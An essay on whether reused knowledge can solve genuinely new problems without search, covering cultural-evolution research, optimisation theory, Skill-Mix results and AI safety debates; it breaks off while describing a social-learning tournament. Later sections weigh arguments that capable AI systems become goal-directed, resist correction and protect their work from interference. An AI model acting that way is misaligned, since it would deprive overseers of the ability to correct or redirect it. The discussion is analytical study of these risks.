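# Can Reused Knowledge Solve Genuinely New Problems Without Search?

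## What reuse, search and novelty mean

People and machines solve problems in two broad ways, by reuse and by search. Reuse means applying or recombining methods already learned from other people or, for an AI model, from training data, as when a cook follows a grandmother's bread recipe. Search means generating several candidate answers, plans or programs for the problem at hand, testing them, and keeping or improving the better ones, as when a cook bakes six loaves with different amounts of water and keeps the best. Most real work mixes the two. Researchers in anthropology, psychology and AI disagree about how much reuse can achieve alone, especially on a problem that nobody has solved before.

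The disagreement matters for predicting what very capable AI systems will be like. Search over outcomes, which is roughly what people mean by planning, is a special case of search that judges courses of action by the results they would have in the world. If inherited methods suffice for everything, a system could become highly competent without planning. If new problems require search, a system that solves them may also plan, but it may not, since a program that looks for a proof only has to compare proofs.

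### The cultural-inheritance view

The best-developed case for reuse comes from the study of human evolution. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans live in almost every habitat on land because they learn from one another, and that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one. Their opponents, including the psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, instead credit "improvisational intelligence", the ability to invent tools on the spot by reasoning about cause and effect.

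Boyd and colleagues rest much of their case on natural experiments. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's British expedition at King William Island in the Arctic. The crew had a large library and had set out with three years of food. They all died, though the Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a millennium. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903–1904 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs. His whole crew survived. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost skills of this kind when an epidemic in the 1820s killed their older, knowledgeable members. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered that these tools existed but could not work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

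These cases are good evidence that a small group cannot quickly reinvent what took many generations to build, although Franklin's crew also had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, which would have made it harder for them to invent anything. The cases give little reason to think that the Netsilik way of life arose without search, because someone had to find out that autumn caribou skin makes the warmest parka.

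Boyd and colleagues accept this and support it with a mathematical argument. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit *b*, and working it out for oneself reduces that benefit by *c*. An individual learner then gets *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids that loss but gets *b* only with probability *p*, the chance that the copied behaviour still suits the current environment, so an imitator's average return is *pb*. While imitators are rare, *p* is high and copying gives the higher return. But pure imitators free ride on what individual learners work out. As imitators multiply, they increasingly copy other imitators, the information goes out of date, and *p* falls. Copying stops spreading when *pb* = *b* − *c*, and everyone's average return is then the same as in a population with no imitation.

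Culture makes a population better off only when it helps the population produce better information. One way is for people to learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is not. Another is to accumulate small improvements. About half of all small random changes to a decent bow design make the bow better, while a large random change almost always makes it worse. A third way is to combine existing techniques, which takes hardly any insight. If a hunter copies the bow of the best local bowyer and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter in the next village, the result may be better than every earlier bow "without anyone inventing anything new".

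Joseph Henrich developed the position in the book *The Secret of Our Success*. In lecture slides summarizing the book, Henrich (2016) attributes human success to cumulative bodies of cultural information rather than intelligence, and argues that larger and better connected populations, which he calls collective brains, produce more complex tools. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich*, he gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. A light rinse makes it edible, but the poison still builds up slowly in the body. South American peoples arrived at a long procedure that removes the danger. Henrich says nobody had to understand the procedure, because households that processed the root more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and neighbours copied many things they did, including their recipes. He also thinks people underestimate how much novelty comes from mistakes.

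So even in its strongest form, the cultural view involves a lot of search. Variants arise, are tested in use, and the better ones are kept by selective copying, but this happens across a population over generations, and no one person needs to keep track of it all. Individuals also search. Around 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to steady a kayak well enough to fire a gun from it. He tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders, which worked badly. Younger hunters made cruder copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and in that position the plates worked. The resulting keel came from trial, borrowing and accident, and Boyd and colleagues themselves describe cultural learners as people who start their search closer to the best design.

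### From human culture to models trained on text

The argument can be extended to large AI models, which learn from an enormous sample of what people have written. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to print, markets and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, a model reorganises human knowledge but does not gather more. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) turns this idea into a research method. If a model trained only on people's words and pictures acquires an ability, then cultural transmission alone can produce that ability.

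Training rewards average accuracy, so Farrell and colleagues expect models to do best in situations common in their data and worst in situations that are rare or "entirely novel". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a newer statement of the position, repeats the point and adds that a model may give no sign that a situation is unlike those in its data.

This argument fits a base model best, which is a language model trained to predict text, without further training to reason at length. It fits a reasoning model less well, because developers train that kind by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. When the reward goes to correct answers, this training can strengthen a method that works even if few people ever wrote it down. Learning from culture also doesn't rule out search. Human writing is full of people trying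 something, noticing that it failed and trying something else, so a model could learn the practice of search along with its results. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) starts from much the same premise, that language carries the compressed output of many minds, but reaches a far more hopeful conclusion about general AI.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Every search has a source of candidates, a test, and a rule for choosing which candidates to keep or build on. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system with all three. Its candidates are small computer programs. Its test measures how well a program compresses the examples it has to explain, and an evolutionary procedure varies the better candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, because blind enumeration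 of programs would take far too long.

The test is often the weakest part of a search. A verifier is a procedure that reliably determines whether a candidate answer is correct, such as software that checks each step of a formal proof. A searcher with a verifier can try thousands of bad candidates safely, because the verifier will reject them. If the searcher must rely on judgement instead, trying more candidates can make it more likely to pick a wrong answer that looks right.

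Machine-learning researchers distinguish direct from amortised optimisation. For each new problem *x*, a direct optimiser searches possible answers *y* for the one with the highest score *S*(*x*, *y*). An amortised optimiser is trained beforehand on many pairs of problems and good answers, which are used to fit a function *f* from problems to answers. Solving a new problem then takes only one evaluation of *f*(*x*). The method is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses, as a loan is spread over its payments.

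One small puzzle is to measure out 4 litres using a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a tap. A direct optimiser starts with both jugs empty and lists every arrangement it can reach in one move (filling a jug, emptying it, or pouring it into the other), then every arrangement it can reach in two, and so on. Within five moves it finds twelve arrangements, none with 4 litres. At six moves it finds a solution, which is to fill the large jug, pour from it into the small one until that is full, empty the small one, pour in the remaining 2 litres, refill the large jug, and top up the small one from it, leaving 4 litres in the large jug.

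An amortised solver that has seen solved jug puzzles gives this recipe immediately. The same recipe yields 6 litres with jugs of 7 and 4 litres, so a solver asked for 6 succeeds without search on numbers it has never seen. Asked for 5 litres, it fails if it knows only this recipe. A direct optimiser searches as before and finds an eight-move answer that starts by filling the small jug. But an amortised solver trained on enough varied puzzles might have learned the arithmetic behind all of them, and then it would also solve the 5-litre puzzle without search. How well reuse works on new problems therefore depends on how general the learned function is, which is hard to tell from a few successes.

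With unlimited computing power, the direct optimiser finds the best possible answer. The amortised optimiser approaches the best guess at what the answers in its training data look like, and those answers can be much worse than the best possible one. Engineers often combine the two, using a learned function to propose good candidates and a search to check and improve them. People seem to do something similar, relying on habit for familiar tasks and deliberating when a task is new and important enough.

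### Where search can sit

The 4-litre recipe is a product of amortised search, which is search done earlier, in training or by other people, whose results a solver stores and later produces directly. Someone who watches only the final performance doesn't see the earlier search, even though there was a lot of it. There are at least eight places to look for it in an AI system.

| Where the search sits | What happens there | What "without search" would mean |
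|---|---|---|
| Earlier human inquiry | People try variants over years or generations and pass on what works | Nobody ever had to look for the method |
| Training | Reinforcement learning has the model make many attempts and strengthens what led to success | The model learned only from other people's solutions |
| Hidden activations | The network compares options internally, in a single pass from input to output | The network maps the problem straight to an answer |
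| A written chain of thought | The model tries an approach in text, finds a fault and tries another | The model answers at once |
| Repeated sampling | The model produces many separate answers, and a verifier or a vote picks one | The model gets one attempt |
| Weight updates on the task | The model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, change to fit the examples in the problem itself | The weights stay fixed after training |
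| Code the model writes | Programs run through candidates, or the model tests and repairs the programs | The model cannot run code |
| Teams of agents | Several copies pursue different approaches and build on the best | One copy works alone |

Preventing one of these forms of search doesn't prevent the others. A model that has to answer immediately may still compare options in its hidden activations, though researchers disagree about how much search a network with a fixed number of layers could do in one pass. A long chain of thought may also involve no search, because the model may only be carrying out a known method step by step, as in long division on paper.

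Test-time training means updating a model's weights on the examples of the problem it has to solve. Several other entries in the table depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what input it gets, what information it keeps and what it can run. One harness may allow a model a single attempt while another allows the same model ten thousand, so a result may reflect the whole system and provide little evidence about the model alone.

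### Grades of novelty

"New" is about as ambiguous as "without search". A new combination joins known parts in a way the solver hasn't seen. A new rule is one the solver hasn't seen, but in a familiar format, such as an unfamiliar pattern in a number sequence. A new concept is an idea or method that nobody had before.

These grades correspond loosely to the three kinds of creativity that the philosopher Margaret Boden describes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity links familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity uses the generative rules of an accepted style of thinking to produce ideas nobody has had before. Transformational creativity changes the rules. For example, chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have arrived at the structure of benzene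 until Friedrich von Kekulé allowed the string to close into a ring. New combinations match combinational creativity fairly well, and new concepts match transformational creativity fairly well. New rules match exploratory creativity less well, because exploratory creativity works within accepted rules, while a puzzle-solver has to infer a rule that somebody else made up.

The borders are not firm either. Some theorists hold that transformation is exploration one level up, a search through possible rules instead of possible structures. Boden disagrees because exploration leaves the starting rules unchanged, but she concedes that there is no clear-cut line, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether a discovery is a new concept or a clever combination of old ones.

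In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest kind of novelty for computers, because a program can produce endless combinations but picking out the interesting ones takes the associations an adult has built up over a lifetime. Models trained on a large part of human writing have since acquired many of those associations.

Boden also separates ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. For an AI model, the corresponding question is what the training data contained. A problem is out-of-distribution when it differs in a stated respect from the examples a system was trained on. For a solver whose examples all began with the large jug, the 5-litre puzzle is out-of-distribution only in its opening move. Researchers sometimes create such a gap on purpose with a counterfactual variant, a familiar task with one of its usual assumptions changed, such as addition in base 9,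 where 7 + 5 is 13. The opposite worry is contamination, where the training data contains test items, or so many similar ones that the test is no longer new.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet criticised the field for measuring skill at particular tasks. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can reach almost any level at one game and still be unable to play another. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, a definition that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* adopts. It accounts for what the system started with (its priors), how much it has seen (its experience), and how far the tasks depart from that experience (their generalisation difficulty). By this definition, if two systems score equally on the same tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience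 is more intelligent. Case and Danger connect this to an older distinction in psychology between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills gained from solving past problems, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal efficiently with new kinds of problems.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles each show a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and ask the solver to apply it. As *PotARCin* (2026) explains, the examples are the experience and the rule is the skill, so the learning happens within a single puzzle. The definition does not specify how the solver learns the rule. One solver may immediately recognize that the rule resembles one it already knows, while another may test a thousand candidate rules and keep the one that fits. If both get the answer from the same examples, they receive the same score.

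## The arguments from novelty to search and from search to goals

Recognition and search may earn the same score on a puzzle, but some AI safety researchers think the two will come apart on harder problems. They argue that recognition fails when a problem is new enough, that search then has to take over, and that a system which searches well enough to do original work in the real world will behave as if it has goals. The argument has four premises:

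1. A genuinely new problem has no stored answer.
2. A solver without a stored answer has to generate candidates and test them.
3. A solver that can do this for many different new problems has a general ability to search.
4. When the search is over outcomes in the world, this ability makes the solver goal-directed.

If all four are true, an AI system that can cure a disease or design a new kind of engine will also steer events toward outcomes, even if its developers did not intend it to.

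### Why a new problem might require search

Psychologists were debating the need to generate and test candidates long before AI researchers were. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking consists of blind variation and selective retention. A thinker varies ideas without knowing which will work, then keeps the ones that do. The variation is blind because a person who knew beforehand which idea would work would already have the answer.

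Gabora (2013) rejects the theory, arguing that one sketch for a painting changes the standard the artist applies to the next, so the sketches never compete under a common test as animals of one generation do. This is a good objection to the analogy with natural selection but a weaker one to search, because people can try things and improve on the better ones while changing their minds about what "better" means. Even Simonton (2001), a defender of Campbell, accepts in *Creativity as cognitive selection* that creativity uses more than one mental process, which leaves open whether every new idea needs trial and error.

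The AI version of the argument appears in a written debate from September 2021 between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches for an input that reality will turn into a high-scoring output. He pointed out that the same person gets food in very different environments, and argued that something in the person must therefore, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food.

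Barnett and Gillen give a fuller version in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They consider tasks on the scale of curing cancer, where people can say what success would look like but can't list the steps. Such projects keep running into obstacles that nobody foresaw. For example, a rocket designer may test a supplier's steel, find it poor, and have to renegotiate or switch suppliers. Barnett and Gillen argue that the number of possible obstacles is unlimited, so no system can have memorised a strategy for each, and a capable system must work out strategies as it goes. This also takes less work. If a project could meet any of a million obstacles but meets only fifty, preparing for all of them takes 20,000 times as much work as solving the fifty.

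That calculation assumes that every obstacle needs its own preparation. But a general method learned beforehand, like the arithmetic behind the jug puzzles, may deal with thousands of obstacles, so the strength of the argument depends on how wide a range of obstacles learned methods can handle.

### How far recombination reaches

A solver with no stored answer may still have all the parts of one. Suppose it has 1,000 skills and a problem calls for four of them. The number of possible sets is

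(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 41,417,124,750,

or about 4.14 × 10¹⁰. The division by 24 removes sets that differ only in order. A solver that can combine any four of its skills can therefore do some 41 billion different things without learning a single new skill, and it can't have seen an example of most of them.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain how a model could acquire so many combinations. Their theory starts from the errors a model makes in predicting text. Some errors are unavoidable because a human writer could have continued the sentence in several ways. The rest, which they call excess entropy, come from misunderstanding. For example, if councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, a reader knows that "they" means the councillors, while a poor model may give each group a 50%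 chance. Measurements of how models improve with size suggest that making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess entropy.

The theory also assumes that understanding each passage takes a random handful of skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages and a tenfold increase in scale reduces this to 5%. If we join the passages in random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs, which was the smaller model's rate for single passages. Each pair uses twice as many skills as a single passage, and we can regroup these skills into random pairs. The mathematics that guaranteed the smaller model some level of competence on single skills then guarantees the larger model the same level on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

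The number of sets grows much faster than any training corpus could, so if a model does well on even a tenth of them, it must have learned to handle sets it never saw. But Arora and Goyal measure competence with multiple-choice questions about passages of the same general kind as the training data, and they state that their definition doesn't cover changes in the kind of text. Their theory is about new combinations and gives no reason to expect success with new rules or concepts.

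*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models combine skills. The researchers collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question they drew *k* skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences that illustrated every skill. One question asked for a text about duelling that used self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote about a duellist who declared victory as certain as a falling object and said that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a four-skill question. GPT-4 got full marks on 52% of the four-skill questions, 36% of the five-skill questions and 29% of the six-skill questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got full marks on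 8% of the four-skill questions.

To show that these texts were new, it isn't enough to count combinations. With 101 skills there are only about 4.1 million sets of four, or 408 million with the topics included, and a training corpus may contain 50 billion sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often a given combination should turn up in a corpus, using the formula

*p*ₛᵏ × *p*ₜ × *L*,

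where *p*ₛ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144), *p*ₜ is the average frequency of a topic (at most 0.0022) and *L* is the number of sentences (at most 5 × 10¹⁰). For four skills the formula gives nearly five occurrences, so a model may well have seen the combination before. For five skills it gives at most 0.07, and for six at most 0.001.

These figures apply to a harder version of the test. The researchers removed 17 common skills and gave a model no credit for a skill it mentioned by name. GPT-4 still got full marks on 12% of the five-skill questions and 8% of the six-skill questions. At most 7% of the five-skill combinations could have been in the corpus, so at least five-twelfths of GPT-4's five-skill successes were new. Nearly all of its six-skill successes were new. The estimate treats skills as statistically independent, which the researchers checked only for pairs.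 If writers tend to use certain skills together, the corpus contains more of the larger combinations than the formula implies.

So a solver can produce something new without a stored copy of it. Whether GPT-4 did so without search is less clear, because the researchers' method included two small searches. They let each model revise its first answer, which sometimes helped a lot, and they counted the best of three attempts at each question.

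### Choosing the combination

Skill-Mix also leaves out a large part of ordinary problem-solving. The researchers chose the skills and gave the model a definition and an example of each, whereas a scientist with a new problem has to find out which methods to use.

The count of 41 billion is also a problem for reuse. If testing one set of four methods takes a second, testing them all takes about 1,300 years, or more than 31,000 if the order of the methods matters. No person or machine solves problems this way. An experienced solver knows which methods are likely to be relevant. If that knowledge reduces the 1,000 methods to ten, only 210 sets of four remain, and testing them takes three and a half minutes.

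In this example, reused knowledge rules out nearly all the possibilities, and search only has to find the right four methods among the ten that remain. A solver with slightly better judgement might pick the right four immediately, without searching. But the ten have to include the right four. On a problem unlike anything the solver has met, its sense of what is relevant may mislead it, as it misled the chemists who assumed that strings of carbon atoms had two loose ends. The solver then has to consider methods that look unpromising, and the number of possible sets rises quickly. Twenty candidate methods give 4,845 sets of four, and a hundred give almost four million.

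The argument from novelty is therefore most plausible as a claim about degree. The less a solver can tell from experience which methods fit a problem, the more candidates it has to test. Some new problems need a great deal of search, while others need none because experience with similar ones is enough to identify the right method.

### From search to goals

Some searches, such as the search for a formal proof, aren't about the world. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could get very advanced capabilities from a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, without building a single agent with long-range aims. In a 2022 essay, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals could compete with systems that plan far ahead, because the world is too unpredictable for extra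 intelligence to help much with long-term planning.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this for mathematics. He told Ngo that it would plausibly be much easier to build a system that was superhuman at formal theorem-proving without being "agentic", meaning without pursuing its own goals as people do. Such a system might combine a huge memory of shallow proof patterns with a very deep search. But he also said human mathematics is full of goals, because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

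Open-ended work includes choosing such subgoals, which takes more than following instructions. Games without instructions test this ability directly, because the player has to discover what counts as winning. But choosing a subgoal doesn't amount to searching over outcomes. When a mathematician's program picks a lemma to prove, the test of success is still formal. Subgoals about the world, such as getting better steel, are different. Yudkowsky argued that science is more dangerous than theorem-proving because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and then look for experiments that would distinguish between them. Choosing an experiment means predicting the effects of one's own actions. Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that a system would be less dangerous if it only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run.

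Barnett and Gillen offer a formal way to draw this line. They call a goal consequentialist when it satisfies

MI(*actions*; *success* | *final state*) ≤ ε.

Here MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and ε is a small number. The formula means that once you know how things ended up, learning which actions led there tells you almost nothing more about whether the goal was met. "Bake a loaf that rises" is such a goal. "Follow this recipe" is a constraint, because success depends on what the baker does, regardless of how the loaf turns out. Most real tasks combine the two. A chess player, for example, has to reach checkmate using legal moves. Barnett and Gillen accept that a powerful system could have many constraints and pursue its goals imperfectly. They argue only that it must be goal-directed enough to get past the obstacles it meets.

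Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, says in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that an AI system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. The system doesn't need to feel desire. Long projects in a surprising world need this persistence, so he expects AI systems that become good at such projects to also want things in this sense. He adds that a system may not want what its developers trained it to want, just as people invented birth control even though evolution selected them for having descendants.

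Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that this conflates adapting to obstacles with having a goal that is hard to change. A system that answers "Which action would produce the most X?" very well, whatever X is, could guide a long project to success, because its users can ask again whenever an obstacle appears. It adapts to obstacles, so it "wants" X by Soares's definition, but its users can make it want Y by typing a different question. Warnings about AI systems that resist correction concern a goal that users can't change so easily. Another commenter observed that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if someone tips over the board.

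One reply was that people should look at the whole system. A language model may have no lasting aim, but a harness that keeps prompting it for the next step toward a fixed target can be as persistent as any agent. This is right, and it means the target may be in ordinary code that a person can read and edit. Yudkowsky drew a less comforting conclusion from the similar case of a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. He said it becomes dangerous as soon as someone gives it the real world as its hypothetical. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise attributes the danger to the difficulty of searching for powerful plans, even when an AI system only writes the plans down.

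For open-ended work, where learned methods leave many candidates to test, the argument from novelty supports fairly well the conclusion that a system able to solve new problems in the world can find effective plans, some of which would do harm if anyone carried them out. It does little to support the conclusion that the system will keep a goal from one task to the next and defend it against people. That conclusion needs further premises about training. Even a system with a lasting goal might have other goals that restrain it. A later reviewer of Soares's post noted that people can want to finish a long project and also want to behave with integrity.

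### The charge of circularity

Ngo asked Yudkowsky why a planning system couldn't choose its plans in a non-consequentialist way. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan just is a path to an outcome. He said that even a mindless time machine whose outputs happened to lead to more paperclips would count as consequentialist. Soares calls his own thesis "almost tautological". If a claim is true by definition, no experiment could refute it, but it also gives no information about what future AI systems will be like.

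The word "search" has a similar problem. Yudkowsky noted that a cat may catch a mouse by reflex, without any visible search at the time. The reflexes are suited to catching mice because earlier failures adjusted them. *The Principle of Blind Variation* generalises this to all knowledge that guides problem-solving, holding that it came from earlier trial and error. That may well be true, but if slow successes are taken to show search and quick ones to show the stored results of search, every success supports the theory.

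Keeping amortised search separate from search on the problem at hand avoids this difficulty. The claim "solving this problem required new search" can then be false, because a solver might give the right answer without comparing alternatives, however much searching went into its earlier learning. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, similarly tries to make claims about blindness testable. He thinks both sides of the debate over Campbell had failed to define the term. He describes each idea by three quantities that a researcher could in principle estimate: the probability that the thinker produces it, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about that usefulness. But if a theorist also counts an idea as creative only when its usefulness came as a surprise, creative ideas will be blind by definition.

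One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that any sequence of behaviour maximises some mathematical measure of value, so "it acts as if it has a goal" can describe even a stone lying on the ground. Describing a system this way is informative only if someone specifies the goal first and then checks whether the system reaches it when circumstances change.

Defenders of reuse can make the same mistake by calling any discovery a recombination, since every proof uses known symbols and every machine uses known materials. Skill-Mix avoids this by fixing the list of parts before the test begins.

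### What each side should expect to see

Once the definitions are fixed, the two sides predict different experimental results. Most of the experiments vary either how much a solver can search or how new the problem is.

| Experiment | Result that favours reuse | Result that favours search |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only one immediate answer, then allow many attempts | New problems gain no more from extra attempts than familiar ones | New problems gain much more than equally difficult familiar ones |
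| Change one assumption in a familiar task | The solver adjusts immediately | The solver gives the usual answer until it can test alternatives |
| Move from new combinations to new rules and new concepts | Immediate answers stay accurate | Accuracy falls unless the solver does more computation |
| Disable the comparison of options inside a network | The network still solves new problems | The network fails on new problems and keeps its familiar skills |

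Experimenters must match the problems for difficulty, because search also helps with familiar problems such as long multiplication. Failure without search is ambiguous, since a better-trained solver might have succeeded. Success without search is stronger evidence, provided the experimenter has ruled out both contamination and hidden comparison inside the network.

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would be very surprised if the problems he thought of as search problems turned out not to be. He also suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger would not by itself produce general intelligence. That second prediction is now hard to judge, because developers also trained models by reinforcement learning and gave them tools, which added several kinds of search.

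The step from search to goals needs separate tests. If Christiano is right, developers should be able to build systems that complete long projects and switch to a new target as soon as a user asks. If skill at long projects brings lasting goals, more capable systems should increasingly stick to an old target, or protect their work from interference that has nothing to do with the task. Evidence of adaptability alone can't decide between these predictions, because a user-controlled tool needs adaptability as much as an agent does. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlate at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. This fits Soares's claim that long tasks reward the ability to get around obstacles, but models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things.

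One of Soares's critics gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Readers can test the first prediction by judging the novels, but the participants in the discussion had no agreed way to measure how tool-like a system is. One of them thought that finding one would take substantial new science.

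## Experiments on human copying and invention

Researchers can study reuse and search more directly in people by giving them an unfamiliar problem and recording every attempt. They have used several experiments and models of this kind to examine how much progress a group can make when its members mostly copy one another, and which members search.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested the idea, illustrated by Henrich's cassava example, that a technique can improve without anyone understanding it. They asked students in Lille to speed up a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. The best wheel is a compromise, because a wheel spins more easily when its weights are near the axle but gets a better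 start when the top and right-hand weights are further out.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each student answered ten questions about which of two wheels would roll faster.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so four handovers closed roughly seven-tenths of the initial gap. Scores on the test did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of ten for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

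This took a good deal of search, as each chain built and timed 25 wheels, and each student could keep what had worked and vary it. But 25 wheels is only about one in 830 of those possible, and the students tended to put extra weight towards the top and right, where it helps, rather than choosing at random. This intuition let them rule out most of the bad wheels without rolling them. Derex and colleagues could not tell whether it came from school, from handling other objects or from some built-in sense of physics.

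Another 14 chains also passed on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the other chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six got one covering both principles, 32 got one covering only one, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Those who inherited one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it. They understood that principle better than students who had inherited no theory, but the other one worse. Inherited knowledge can therefore steer a search away from things worth trying.

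The gains in speed have held up well, but the claim that understanding did not improve has not. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon noted that every question on the Lille test offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. A student who assumed that all three answers were equally common would lose about a third of the marks. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote a longer test without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

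In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, and the wheels again got faster. Participants' scores on a knowledge test had no relation to wheel speed, but their written theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

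So people probably learned something about the wheel as they improved it. Researchers still dispute how much they needed to learn. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, argues that selective copying of successful solutions is enough. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* argues instead that people reconstruct a technique by reasoning about how it works, so they can reach good solutions without copying every detail.

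The larger limitation for the question of new problems is that the wheel task never changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that a person who copies a technique without knowing why it works may be stuck when the usual materials run out or the tool has to do a different job. Derex and colleagues could have tested this by tilting the track or switching to heavier weights halfway down the chain. The task also left no room for a new concept, since participants could move four sliders but could not add a fifth spoke. Högberg and colleagues note that an experiment can't test for invention if it doesn't allow it.

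### What happens when everyone copies

Every student in Lille had to try five wheels, but outside the laboratory people can copy without trying anything themselves. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) gives a more exact form of the free-riding argument that Boyd and colleagues make. It describes an imaginary species whose members either learn from the environment or copy a random member of the previous generation.

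As before, *b* is the benefit of the right behaviour, but *c* is now the fraction of it that individual learning uses up. An individual learner therefore gains

*b*(1 − *c*).

Let *q* be the share of copiers in the population, and *u* the chance in each generation that the environment is reshuffled, after which old behaviour is as likely to harm as to help. If copying itself costs nothing, a copier gains on average

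*b*(1 − *q*)(1 − *u*) ÷ [1 − *q*(1 − *u*)].

The formula comes from tracing a copied behaviour back to whoever learned it directly, and adding up the possibilities. That was the person copied with probability 1 − *q*, the person before that with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and so on. Each step back adds another chance *u* that the behaviour has gone out of date.

Rogers drew the curves for *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, so an individual learner gains 0.1. The first few copiers gain 0.2, because nearly everyone they copy has just learned from the environment. Copiers gain less as they spread. When they make up about 56% of the population, they gain 0.1, the same as an individual learner, and copying stops spreading. If everyone copied, the gain would be zero.

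The conclusion that copying leaves a population no better off depends on a changing environment and four further assumptions. Rogers lists these as follows: successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, copiers do not favour the more useful behaviours, nobody improves a behaviour after copying it, and nobody decides whether to copy based on how good the available information is.

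Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer a great deal. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes, works through a model by Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda in which "critical" learners copy first and try for themselves only if the result disappoints them. Suppose learning alone succeeds half the time, for a payoff of 1, and each attempt subtracts 0.2, so an individual learner averages 0.3. Copying subtracts 0.02 and works nine times in ten if the person copied has a good solution. In a population of only critical learners, 91% end up with a good solution and the average payoff is about 0.85. Most of them copy most of the time, while the dissatisfied few search for new solutions, which the others then copy.

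### The social learning tournament

These models compare only two or three ways of learning. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reports a computer tournament that compared 104 strategies. The organisers, who again included Boyd, offered €10,000 for the best one.

Each simulated agent lived in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In every round an agent made one of three moves:

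- Innovate revealed the true payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
- Observe showed a behaviour that another agent was performing, with possible errors in both the behaviour and its payoff.
- Exploit performed a known behaviour and earned its payoff.

Agents earned only when they played Exploit, so they earned nothing in the rounds they spent learning. Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed all together under a range of conditions.

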